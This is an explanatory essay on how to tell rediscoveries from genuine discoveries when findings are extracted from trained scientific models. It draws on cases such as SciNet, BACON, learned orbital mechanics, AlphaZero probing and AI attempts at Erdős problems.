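# Rediscovery and Genuine Discovery in Knowledge Extracted from Scientific Models

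## What counts as a discovery made by inspecting a model?

Scientists train neural networks on genomes, planetary orbits, medical samples and records of games. Such a scientific model is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the function's outputs match recorded data. Most users care about the outputs, such as a protein structure, a diagnosis or a move in a game. Interpretability researchers study what a trained network represents and how it computes its outputs, and some report that this has taught them something about genomes or disease, not just about the network. An extracted finding is a claim about the world that someone reached by inspecting a model rather than just reading its outputs. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has scheduled a workshop on this work, *Interpretability for Discovery*, for 13 December 2026.

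Many extracted findings are rediscoveries, meaning that people had already established them, whether or not the researchers knew it. A genuine discovery is an extracted finding that is true of the world and that nobody knew before. Researchers cannot tell which of the two they have by inspecting the network alone, because its weights do not show whether a finding is already in the literature or whether it is true of the world.

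### How a predictor comes to hold regularities

A predictive network learns from examples rather than from stated laws of its domain. Training repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. If the data follow a pattern and the network has too little capacity to memorise every case, encoding the pattern internally is often the easiest way to reduce the error. That encoding may not be one a scientist would have chosen, and a network with ample capacity may instead rely on a collection of rules that each work for only some cases.

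Planetary positions make a convenient example. Seen from Earth, Mars drifts eastward against the stars, but every two years or so it slows, runs backwards for some weeks and then resumes its course. Seen from the Sun, neither planet does anything of the kind. If the orbits are circles, Earth advances by about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars by about 3.7, and the awkward track in our sky comes from combining these two steady motions. Write $\varphi_E$ and $\varphi_M$ for the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun (the heliocentric angles), and $R_E$ and $R_M$ for the radii of the orbits. The direction $\theta_M$ in which Mars appears from Earth then satisfies

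$$\tan\theta_M = \frac{R_M\sin\varphi_M - R_E\sin\varphi_E}{R_M\cos\varphi_M - R_E\cos\varphi_E}$$

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, trained a network called SciNet using only the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth. The training data were random stretches of 3,665 simulated weekly observations, which spanned Copernicus's lifetime and assumed circular orbits. An encoder compresses the starting angles into two numbers. A second part of the network updates those numbers for each week, and the team restricted it to adding a constant learned in training. A decoder then converts the two numbers back into angles as seen from Earth. When the team inspected the two numbers after training, they found linear combinations of $\varphi_E$ and $\varphi_M$, the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun.

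Heliocentric angles, and weighted sums of them, grow by the same amount every week, so a step that only adds a constant can predict their next values. This doesn't work for the apparent position of Mars, which changes by different amounts. The designers had, in effect, built in a preference for steady motion, which affects how strong the result is as evidence.

### Tools for reading a network

A probe is a small classifier (or, for a quantity such as an angle, a small regression) fitted to predict a property the researcher chooses from a network's internal activations. To probe SciNet for the heliocentric angle of Mars, a researcher would record the network's two internal numbers on many dates, calculate the angle of Mars as seen from the Sun on each date, and fit a simple relation between the numbers and the angle. A good fit on new dates shows that the activations contain the angle, but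 not that the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite language models that encode linguistic properties their training task doesn't require, and recommend altering or removing the information to see whether later computations change as expected. Probes are also limited as a tool for discovery because somebody must supply the labels, so a probe can only look for a concept that a person already has.

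Sparse autoencoders do without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of many features, of which few are active at once. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives the underlying objective as the minimisation of

$$\lVert h - Df \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations, $D$ is a dictionary with one direction per feature, and $f$ lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds $\lambda$ for each active feature. Because a count is hard to optimise, researchers usually penalise the total size of the feature activations instead. In a planetary network larger than SciNet, one feature might be active only in the weeks when Mars appears to move backwards across the sky, and a researcher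 would discover this by looking up the dates when the feature was active.

*Position* (2025) argues that this makes sparse autoencoders powerful tools for finding unknown concepts, even if they are worse than simpler methods at acting on known ones. It suggests using them to look for unsuspected predictors of health outcomes. The argument seems right but incomplete, because the decomposition is not unique. Hu and colleagues note that individual features can differ between separately trained autoencoders while the broader subspaces they occupy stay the same. Someone also has to interpret each feature, and will tend to choose a meaning they already know.

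Attribution measures how much each element of an input contributes to an output. *Bridging Today and the Future of Humanity* (2024), an overview of AI safety, lists several kinds, including removal-based explanations, which delete an element and record the effect, and saliency maps, which mark the influential regions of an image. In a network that forecasts Mars's position from ten years of past positions, attribution might show that the forecast depends mostly on the dates around the last reversal. Hu and colleagues warn that saliency methods can produce convincing pictures that are only weakly related to the network's computation.

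In distillation, the researcher replaces the network with a simpler model or formula that keeps much of its predictive power, such as a short decision tree fitted to SciNet's forecasts, and studies that instead. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits data or reproduces part of a network. It should return something like the tangent formula above when run on SciNet's decoder, and Iten and colleagues propose such a step for when a representation is harder to recognise. The technique is older than modern neural networks. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces it to BACON, a program by Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Herbert Simon that recovered the form of well-known laws by looking for constant ratios, products and differences among measured quantities.

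### Facts about the model and facts about the world

All of these tools initially produce statements about the network they are applied to. One such statement is that SciNet's two internal numbers are linear combinations of the heliocentric angles. This would stay true even if the real planets moved quite differently, because the training data came from a simulation. The experiment yielded no new fact about the world, since Copernicus had already proposed in the sixteenth century that Earth and Mars go round the Sun, and Kepler confirmed it early in the seventeenth from Brahe's measurements. The experiment's designers did not claim a new discovery, and called their cases toy examples.

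The verb "discover" makes it easy for reports to conflate these results. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeated the SciNet set-up, again found linear combinations of the two angles, and concluded that "the neural network has discovered" them. That is a fair description of what training produced, but astronomers had known the result for centuries.

Suppose astronomers in 1845 had trained a network of this type on the recorded positions of Uranus, which had been straying from its calculated path for decades. Suppose too that the error stayed high until they gave the network a few more internal numbers, and that these behaved like the coordinates of an unseen body. The need for extra numbers would have been a fact about the model, and astronomers already knew that Uranus strayed. The new claim would have been that a planet lay at a particular place beyond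 Uranus, and it would have remained a hypothesis until somebody looked for the planet.

We can plausibly learn something from the number of internal variables. In another experiment, Iten and colleagues fed SciNet measurements on qubits, the simplest quantum systems. The prediction error dropped as they raised the number of internal variables to two for one qubit and to six for a pair, which matches the number of parameters that quantum theory assigns.

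Hu and colleagues make the same distinction using the terms within-model and beyond-model discovery. They treat a mechanism found in a network as a source of hypotheses about the domain, because the network may be accurate without working like the process that generated the data. Support for these hypotheses has to come from new datasets, interventions or measurements that are independent of the interpretability analysis and, where possible, of the model.

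### New to a mind and new to history

Two terms from the philosopher Margaret Boden fit this problem well, although she was writing about creativity in general. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who generated it, even if others have had it before. A P-creative idea is also H-creative (H for historical) if it has never occurred before in history. In a National Humanities Center essay for a general audience, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), she gives the example of children who come up with ideas that have been in the textbooks for years. She also qualifies historical novelty there with "so far as we know", since an older source may always turn up.

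Boden also applies her terms to machines. She counts programs that draw scientific generalisations "first discovered centuries ago" as aiming merely for P-creativity, and cites the work on BACON. SciNet belongs with these programs. Nobody gave it the heliocentric description, so the description was new to the system, although people already knew it.

Even the weaker kind of originality can be doubtful. In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, Boden objected that BACON's programmers had arranged the search rules and the data to suit each other, and that the idea that there might be a linear relation was itself a huge creative leap, which the program did not have to make. A similar objection could be made to SciNet's constant weekly step. And if a model's training data include the textbook, the researcher may be extracting a stored copy, which would not be original even in the weaker sense.

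A feature can be new to both a network and the researcher inspecting it even though specialists have known about it for decades. Getting new science out of a model requires historical novelty, meaning that nobody knew the finding before. The finding must also be true to be a genuine discovery, since false ideas can be historically new too.

### Why microscope AI needs genuine discoveries

One proposal for making advanced AI safe, called microscope AI, depends on this distinction. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post about the ideas of Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah proposed training a predictive model on a large body of data, inspecting it with interpretability tools, and using what people learn from it to inform their own actions. The model itself takes no actions, unlike the agents that much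 planning for powerful AI assumes. In the comments, Olah called Hubinger's account pretty accurate and credited the name "microscope AI" to Nick Cammarata.

Olah uses Google Translate as an example. As an ordinary tool it outputs translations, whereas a microscope would reveal the linguistic knowledge implicit in the system. He had earlier compared looking at a network's representations to looking through a telescope. One learns something about the telescope, but "the really remarkable thing is what one learns about the stars".

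Microscopes are meant to let people gain through understanding what they would otherwise gain by letting an agent act, which requires knowledge they don't already have. If a microscope showed its users only what they already knew, their decisions wouldn't change, despite the cost of training a powerful model. Rediscoveries can help check that the microscope works, but they don't add to what people know. People also dispute whether inspection could ever yield enough new knowledge, and Olah himself thinks microscopes are unlikely to compete with agents.

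### Four tests, and a ranking of the evidence

Four tests help to tell a genuine discovery from the alternatives.

- **Absence from the literature.** The finding must not appear in the prior art, that is, in anything already recorded in papers, preprints, patents and databases.
- **Prediction beyond the training data.** The finding must imply something checkable about cases that played no part in training the model or in searching through it. A large autoencoder offers thousands of features, and some will match an interesting pattern by chance.
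- **Experimental confirmation.** Somebody must measure or intervene in the world and get the result that the finding implies. In mathematics a proof takes the place of the experiment.
- **Reachability without the model.** The finding should be one that people would not have reached anyway, for instance by running a baseline, a simpler method, on the same data. What the model added over that comparison is its counterfactual contribution.

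The imagined Uranus network shows that a finding can be true and new yet make almost no counterfactual contribution. Astronomers had speculated in print about a planet beyond Uranus before 1845, so only a claim about its position would have been absent from the literature. That claim would have been a prediction that astronomers could have confirmed with a telescope. But in 1846 Urbain Le Verrier worked out the position by hand from the same irregularities, and Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of it.

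King, whose Robot Scientist project built laboratory machines that choose and run their own experiments, ranks the kinds of evidence for discovery in his August 2026 survey. He puts rediscovery lowest. Recovering a known law or molecule can help show that a system is competent, but it does not establish scientific creativity, because the answer may have been in the training data, the literature or the design of the benchmark. Time-limited evaluation is stronger. The system gets only information available before a chosen date and has to anticipate later discoveries, though King notes that later knowledge can still leak in indirectly. The strongest evidence comes from prospective tests on open problems. King wants the question, the available information, the system's configuration and the human contributions recorded before anyone knows the result. He then wants an independent experiment, observation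 or formal proof, and does not consider review by another language model sufficient.

King also asks for more than an empty search result before calling something new. An evaluator's unfamiliarity with a hypothesis is weak evidence that it is new, and a proper search should extend to whatever information sources the model had. Combining known facts can still count as novelty. His survey describes how, in 1986, Don Swanson connected separate literatures on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a link that no publication had made directly. King judges a discovery by whether the system made a non-trivial causal contribution that changed what people could predict, explain or do.

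King has in mind machines that form and test hypotheses. His ranking needs one adjustment for findings that people extract by inspection, because a cut-off date on the training data does not limit what the person inspecting the model knows. Someone today who inspected a model trained on the positions of Uranus up to 1840 would already know about Neptune, and might well recognise it in activations that an astronomer of the time would have passed over.

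## What does it show when a model recovers known science?

Rediscovery can serve as a positive control for methods that extract findings from scientific models. When a laboratory tests patients' blood for a virus, it usually also tests a positive control, a sample that certainly contains the virus. If this sample comes back negative, the test isn't working and the laboratory throws out the whole batch of results. Similarly, researchers already know Newton's law of gravitation and the basic concepts of chess, so they can check whether their method recovers them from a network trained on orbits or games. If it can't, they have no reason to trust what it returns on genomes or medical samples. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher, argues in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that success in cases where we already know the underlying reality justifies greater faith in cases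 where we don't.

A failed control is strong evidence against a method, but a pass is harder to interpret. Let $W$ be the hypothesis that a method would also work where nobody knows the answer. By Bayes' rule, a pass changes the odds on $W$ as follows:

$$\frac{P(W\mid \text{pass})}{P(\neg W\mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid W)}{P(\text{pass}\mid \neg W)}\times\frac{P(W)}{P(\neg W)}$$

Researchers who know the answer can choose the inputs, the architecture and the stopping point with it in mind. The more they do so, the closer $P(\text{pass}\mid \neg W)$ comes to 1, and the weaker the evidence a pass gives for $W$.

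### What the designers supplied

BACON, an early discovery program, recovered Kepler's third law with three simple rules. If two quantities rise together, it computes their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it computes their product. If a quantity stays constant, it reports a law. The table applies these rules to modern figures for four planets, where $D$ is the average distance from the Sun relative to Earth's and $P$ is the orbital period in years.

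| Planet | $D$ | $P$ | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

Distance $D$ and period $P$ rise together, so the program forms the ratio $D/P$. This ratio falls as $D$ rises, so the program multiplies it by $D$ to get $D^2/P$. Because $D^2/P$ rises as $D/P$ falls, the program multiplies them and gets $D^3/P^2$, which is constant.

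In a 1992 critique of artificial intelligence research, David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that choosing the first two columns was most of the discovery. They doubted that Kepler would have needed thirteen years if he had started with a list of each planet's mean distance and period, and guessed that he might have finished in hours if he had also been told to look for a polynomial relation. Kepler had to work out which quantities were related, and at one stage he tried to explain the planets' spacing by nesting regular solids between their spheres. A 1990 experiment by Yulin Qin and Simon himself gives the objection some support. They gave fourteen people the two columns without labels, and four found Kepler's law. Qin and Simon took this as a sign that people search much as BACON does, but it also suggests that the search is not very hard once somebody has chosen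 the columns.

Modern work replaces the columns with a neural network, but designers still make choices of this kind. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the motions of 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They took positions and velocities at half-hour intervals from NASA's Horizons service, using thirty years of data for training and three for validation. They describe these data as real observations, but Horizons calculates positions from gravitational models fitted to measurements, so a theory of gravitation had already shaped the data.

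The team used a graph network, which represents the bodies as nodes and every pair of bodies as an edge, giving 465 edges in all. Each body $i$ has a single adjustable number $v_i$. For each pair, a small neural network $\mathbf f$ takes the displacement $\mathbf r_{ij}$ between the two bodies, along with their two numbers, and outputs an interaction vector. The model adds up the vectors acting on a body and divides by its number to predict the acceleration:

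$$\mathbf a_i = \frac{1}{v_i}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf f(v_i, v_j, \mathbf r_{ij}), \qquad \mathbf f_{ij} = -\mathbf f_{ji}$$

Training adjusted $\mathbf f$ and the numbers $v_i$ together until the predicted accelerations matched the recorded ones, with an error of about 0.2% on the validation years. Because the equation divides a total interaction by $v_i$ to get an acceleration, $v_i$ corresponds to mass in $F = ma$. The network was given no masses except the Sun's, which was fixed at 1 to set the scale, and the learned values were on average within about 9% of the true ones. The worst estimates were for bodies that hardly disturb anything else, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity and shows up only in its pull on others.

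Lemos and colleagues then detached $\mathbf f$ from the rest of the model and ran symbolic regression on 500 of its input-output pairs. The software tried more than a hundred million formulas built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and scored each by how much accuracy it gained for its added complexity. The winner was

$$\mathbf F = -\frac{G\,M_1M_2}{r^3}\,\mathbf r$$

which is Newton's law. When the team put this formula into the model in place of $\mathbf f$ and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted long trajectories better than the network it came from.

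Lemos and colleagues state which assumptions they built in. Dividing by $v_i$ imposes Newton's second law, and making the two interactions in a pair equal and opposite imposes his third. The network received only relative positions, and the team rotated the data at random during training, so the result could not depend on where the solar system is or which way it faces. They also used spherical coordinates and logarithmic scales, which suit a force that varies greatly with distance. This left open how the force depends on distance and on the two masses. If gravity fell off with the cube of distance, the same procedure could have returned that. But $\mathbf f$ receives no velocities, so the procedure could not have returned a force that depends on speed, as the corrections from general relativity partly do. The control therefore supports using the method on an unknown force between pairs of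 bodies in an otherwise Newtonian world. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, notes that a forerunner of the method did yield a new formula, for the concentration of dark matter in a simulation.

The heliocentric result of Iten and colleagues depended on more human help than it may seem to. *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (2019) describes their network, SciNet, as succeeding with no background knowledge of the system, and some journalists went further. In *Are Neural Networks About to Reinvent Physics?* (Nautilus, 2019), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised such coverage, arguing that people had done much of the work in setting up the problem.

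SciNet's input already contained one of the two heliocentric angles, shifted by 180 degrees, because it included the direction of the Sun from Earth, which is exactly opposite to the direction of Earth from the Sun. The constant weekly step that the designers imposed also helped, and *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* states it as a condition of the result.

Nor do the two angles settle who was right about the solar system. With circular orbits, the position of Mars relative to Earth is

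$$R_M(\cos\varphi_M, \sin\varphi_M) - R_E(\cos\varphi_E, \sin\varphi_E)$$

A follower of Copernicus reads this as the difference between two orbits round the Sun, but a follower of Ptolemy can read it as the motion of a large circle round Earth, turning with Mars's angle $\varphi_M$, that carries a smaller circle turning with $\varphi_E$. Both accounts use the same two steadily increasing angles, so SciNet's internal numbers, which are linear combinations of those angles, fit either equally well. The researchers supplied the heliocentric reading because they knew which account was true.

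### Accurate prediction without the known law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when designers build very little into a model. The team trained a transformer, the general-purpose architecture behind language models, on ten million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, turned every position into a pair of symbols and had the network predict the next symbols, much as a language model predicts words. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeated the planet's last position.

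To test whether the network relied on Newtonian mechanics, the researchers examined how it generalised from a small amount of new data. In Newtonian mechanics, what happens next depends on the state of the system, which consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the quantity to predict was a simple function of this state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset, continuing its training on the new task, and compared the copies' predictions for other orbits. If the network were organised around the Newtonian state, each copy should make similar predictions for orbits in similar states, whichever function it had learned. Instead, the copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

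They also tested for force directly. When they fine-tuned the network on orbits from our solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of points, it predicted the remaining forces poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions. For one sample of systems, the result was $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-a)}+b\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$, where $r$ is the distance, $m_2$ is the star's mass, and $a$ and $b$ are constants, with $a$ small. This looks nothing like Newton's law. Four other samples produced four other formulas, including $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which the force depends on the planet's mass but not on distance. Training a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses didn't help, and gave a force proportional to $m_1/e^r$. Three commercial language models of the time, o3,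 Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did badly in a smaller version of the test, although Newton's law presumably appeared many times in their training data. The prompt included some of the values to be predicted but didn't identify them as forces.

Vafa and colleagues ran a control in which they gave the true state to a simple predictor that copies from the most similar known cases, then applied the same symbolic regression to its predictions. The regression recovered Newton's law for all five samples, so the fault must lie in the transformer or in what fine-tuning did to it. They had no transformer known to use Newtonian forces, which would have shown whether such a network passes the test.

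Two groups took up these possibilities in February 2026. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) blamed the fine-tuning. They repeated the orbital experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear probe to its activations. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the probe's force estimates correlated at 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network and 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw coordinates. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance, which they attribute to narrow fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits the test on our own solar system, which has only one star, but it fits the formulas less well because the systems Vafa and colleagues used for that test had a wide range of star masses.

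Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction, by making the original training look more successful than it was. In a simulated supernova that none of the networks had learned to predict well, the frozen probe's average error in estimating energy was 140%, and full fine-tuning reduced it to 18%.

The evidence that the frozen network contained Newton's law is weaker than the correlation suggests. Internò and colleagues list three formulas from symbolic regression on their probe. Only one contains $1/r^2$, added to a sine term that they label residual noise. None makes the force proportional to the product of the masses. Someone who didn't already know Newton's law would have no obvious reason to keep the $1/r^2$ term and discard the sine term. A similar problem arises with their simulation of a red supergiant, where the formula for internal energy included an unexpected term proportional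 to density times velocity squared. They accept the term as a correction for kinetic energy because its units match. But internal energy by definition excludes the energy of bulk motion, so the term could equally be an artefact that happens to have the right units.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to the network's design. The 7,000 bins start out as unrelated symbols, so the network has to learn which ones are neighbours. A linear probe could only roughly recover positions from the symbols' internal codes in the network that Vafa's team had released ($R^2$ of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). A distorted map of space makes it hard to compute distances, and therefore an inverse-square force. Liu and colleagues switched to continuous coordinates, added noise during training to make predictions stable, and then varied how many past positions the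 network received.

With 100 past positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the pattern reversed, and force reached about 0.999. One can see why from the arithmetic of motion. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\mathbf x_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf x_t - \mathbf x_{t-1} + \mathbf a\,\Delta t^2$$

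A network given only the last two positions has to compute the acceleration $\mathbf a$, which gives the force. With a longer record, it can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, as Kepler did, and this predicted better over long stretches. The team chose a window of two because they knew that Newton's law fixes the next position from the last two. So the network learned Newtonian forces after its designers had supplied a fact about Newtonian mechanics, as in Lemos's case, though they supplied much less here.

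These results may explain the disagreement. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an $R^2$ of at most about 0.83, and Liu and colleagues could read force at least that well from a network that seemed to be fitting ellipses. The comparison is only suggestive because the networks and data differ. But a fairly good readout of force does not show that a network computes orbits from forces. In a blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Ziming Liu concludes that many internal models can do equally well when a network has only one task.

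Sometimes the data fit more than one law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares an inverse-square attraction with a spring-like pull that grows in proportion to distance. In units where the two are equal at radius 1, an object moving round that circle at unit speed follows the same path under both, so even a perfect, endless recording of its motion would fit both laws. If an experimenter releases the object from rest at radius 2, its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the inverse-square law and 2 under the other. A network trained only on the circle could predict it perfectly, and inspecting the network would not reveal which law was at work. Vafa and colleagues trained on many different orbits, which removes this ambiguity, so the ambiguity can't explain their result.

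In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue from Vafa's experiment that interpretability research interprets the model and not the world, and that researchers cannot extract explanatory structure after training if nothing encouraged it during training. The first claim is right, but the second relies heavily on one experiment. The February studies found some force information in ordinary transformers and traced much of the failure to how positions were encoded or how the network was tested.

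### What a probe can return

Chess offers a control in which the designers supplied much less of the answer. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts in its network. They used many concepts that programmers had already written into conventional chess engines, such as whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop), how mobile the pieces are, and the overall evaluation of a position. For each concept, they trained linear probes at every block of the network and at many points during its training.

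Probes could predict many of the concepts more accurately from the network's activations than from its raw input, which suggests that the network was computing them. The researchers also used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of who was winning. Piece count mattered most early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only later. Since AlphaZero wasn't trained on human games, this is better evidence than SciNet's angles that a network can arrive at concepts people also use. But the evidence is still only correlational, as McGrath and colleagues say, and it doesn't establish that the network uses these concepts to choose its moves.

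The method also has a selection effect. Write $H$ for the set of human concepts on the researchers' list and $N$ for the set of concepts in the network. Probing estimates

$$\frac{|H\cap N|}{|H|}$$

which is the share of the human list that the network contains. It gives no information about how much of the network lies outside the list. Suppose one network contains 100 concepts, all of which have human names, and another contains the same 100 along with 900 that no player has ever thought of. The same 100 probes would succeed on both. A long run of successes can therefore make a network look thoroughly human when the researchers have only tested for human concepts. The probes' errors offer a slight hint of something else, since McGrath and colleagues found that their reconstructions of human concepts tended to be incomplete. But an imperfect fit could mean that the network has a different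 concept, a cruder version of the human one, or the same one in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The orbital studies have the same limitation, which in their case affects the interpretation of failures as well as successes. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their test requires specifying a theory in advance, so a failure shows only that the network doesn't generalise according to that theory. Liu and colleagues, working four centuries after Kepler, found ellipses because they thought to probe for them, and they also acknowledge that a probe's user must know what to look for. A network with a correct but unfamiliar account of orbits might fail tests for both Newton's and Kepler's theories, and researchers could easily mistake it for one that had memorised its data.

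Finding concepts that aren't on the list requires methods that work without labels. McGrath and colleagues made a start by breaking AlphaZero's activations into recurring components and looking for ones related to its choice of moves. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a later search for chess concepts that human players didn't have.

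## Is the finding absent from the literature?

A method that works without labels may return something that isn't on the researchers' own list of concepts, and they then have to find out whether anyone else has already described it. Finding a precedent settles the question, but finding none does not, because they may have searched in the wrong place or used the wrong words. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) is based on the principle that a paper is novel only relative to some body of earlier work. A claim of novelty therefore means little unless the researchers say where they searched.

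### What counts as already known

In the simplest case, a paper states the finding, though the statement can still be hard to find. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The people who wrote the 1981 paper seem not to have noticed the connection, so a search for Erdős's question by name would have missed it.

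A finding can also be recorded in a database without any paper discussing it. Protein databases hold millions of annotations that software assigned, and one database may hold an annotation that another lacks.

Other findings follow from published papers that nobody has put together. Don Swanson, who connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, called this "undiscovered public knowledge". In 1988 he published another example, connecting magnesium with migraine through eleven indirect links. A search for such a conclusion finds nothing, even though every premise is in print. How much the published premises should count against a finding depends on how hard they were to connect. Feng and colleagues class the answer to one Erdős problem as new but note that it follows immediately from existing results. Swanson, by contrast, had to read two medical literatures that hardly referred to each other.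 Partial precedents raise a similar difficulty. For example, earlier work on the lengths of DNA fragments in blood bears on a claimed marker for Alzheimer's disease.

Knowledge that practitioners have but haven't written down is the hardest to search for. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan tested for such knowledge in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024). They trained a network on police mugshots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to predict whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial. To learn what the network was responding to, they generated pairs of artificial faces that differed in their predicted chance of detention, and asked people to describe the difference. The descriptions pointed to two features. Judges were less likely to detain defendants who looked well groomed and those with fuller, heavier faces.

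Demographic differences such as race did not explain these features, nor did facial traits that psychologists had already studied, such as attractiveness and trustworthiness. But people might have known about the features without publishing them, or even without being able to describe them. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore showed people real mugshots and asked them to guess which defendants the judge had detained. Someone who senses what sways judges should guess well even if they can't explain how. The network's predictions kept most of their power after the analysis took these guesses into account, so the network had picked up more than this common intuition. The economists also consulted a small group of people who work in the criminal justice system, and concluded that experts didn't know about the features either.

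This design is good because it tests what people can do as well as what they can say. The conclusion is more convincing for heavy faces than for grooming, though, because defence lawyers commonly tell clients to look tidy in court. A link between grooming and leniency would hardly have surprised them, even if nobody had measured it in mugshots.

### How much a clean search is worth

Suppose that a share $p$ of candidate findings are new, and that a search misses a share $m$ of the precedents that exist. If the search never mistakes a new finding for an old one, the chance that a finding is new after a clean search is

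$$P(\text{new}\mid\text{clean}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,m}$$

If 40 of 100 candidates are new and 60 have precedents, a search that misses 20% of precedents finds none for 12 of the 60. It returns 52 clean results, of which 40 (77%) are new. A search that misses half finds none for 30 of the 60 and returns 70 clean results, of which 40 (57%) are new. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

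| Share of candidates that are new | Search misses 5% | Search misses 20% | Search misses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 36% | 18% |
| 40% | 93% | 77% | 57% |
| 70% | 98% | 92% | 82% |

If most of what a method returns is rediscovery, a careful literature search that finds no match still leaves a lot of doubt about whether a finding is new. The share of known concepts among a model's features therefore affects how confident we can be that the remaining features are new.

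A second search helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two independent searches each miss 20% of precedents, together they miss only 4%, which would raise the 77% to 94%. In practice, both searches will tend to miss a precedent that uses unfamiliar terminology, so asking someone from a neighbouring field is probably more useful than running another query on the same database.

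### New solutions that turned out to be old

Nobody has measured $p$ or $m$ for findings extracted from scientific models. The closest thing to a measurement comes from mathematics, where AI systems have attempted hundreds of problems that a public list marked as open. Their answers are outputs rather than findings extracted from their internals, but the problem of establishing novelty is the same.

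Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects problems Erdős posed and marks each as open or solved. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) counts 685 of the 1,105 problems as open at the end of October 2025. Feng and colleagues explain that "open" roughly meant that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and found none.

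That autumn, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was trying out ChatGPT to check the literature when, according to Scientific American, it pointed him to a reference for one of the open problems. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who had gone on leave from academia to work at OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, since the label "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and Weil deleted the post. The solutions GPT-5 found were already in the literature, though finding them was useful.

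A system can also work out a solution without anybody realising that it is already in print. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems then marked as open. Feng and colleagues definitively graded 200 of its answers and found errors in 137. Another 50 were technically correct but relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős can't have intended. The other 13 were correct and addressed the real question. For five of these, Aletheia had identified a solution already in the literature. For three more, it had worked out its own solution, but the team later found published precedents. The remaining five seemed new.

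The team at one point counted nine apparently new solutions, but the count fell as the team and outside experts searched the literature further. About five in nine early verdicts of "new", or 56%, therefore held up. This is close to the 57% in the example above, but the numbers are too small for the agreement to mean much. The team found that the longest and hardest step was establishing whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the intended question.

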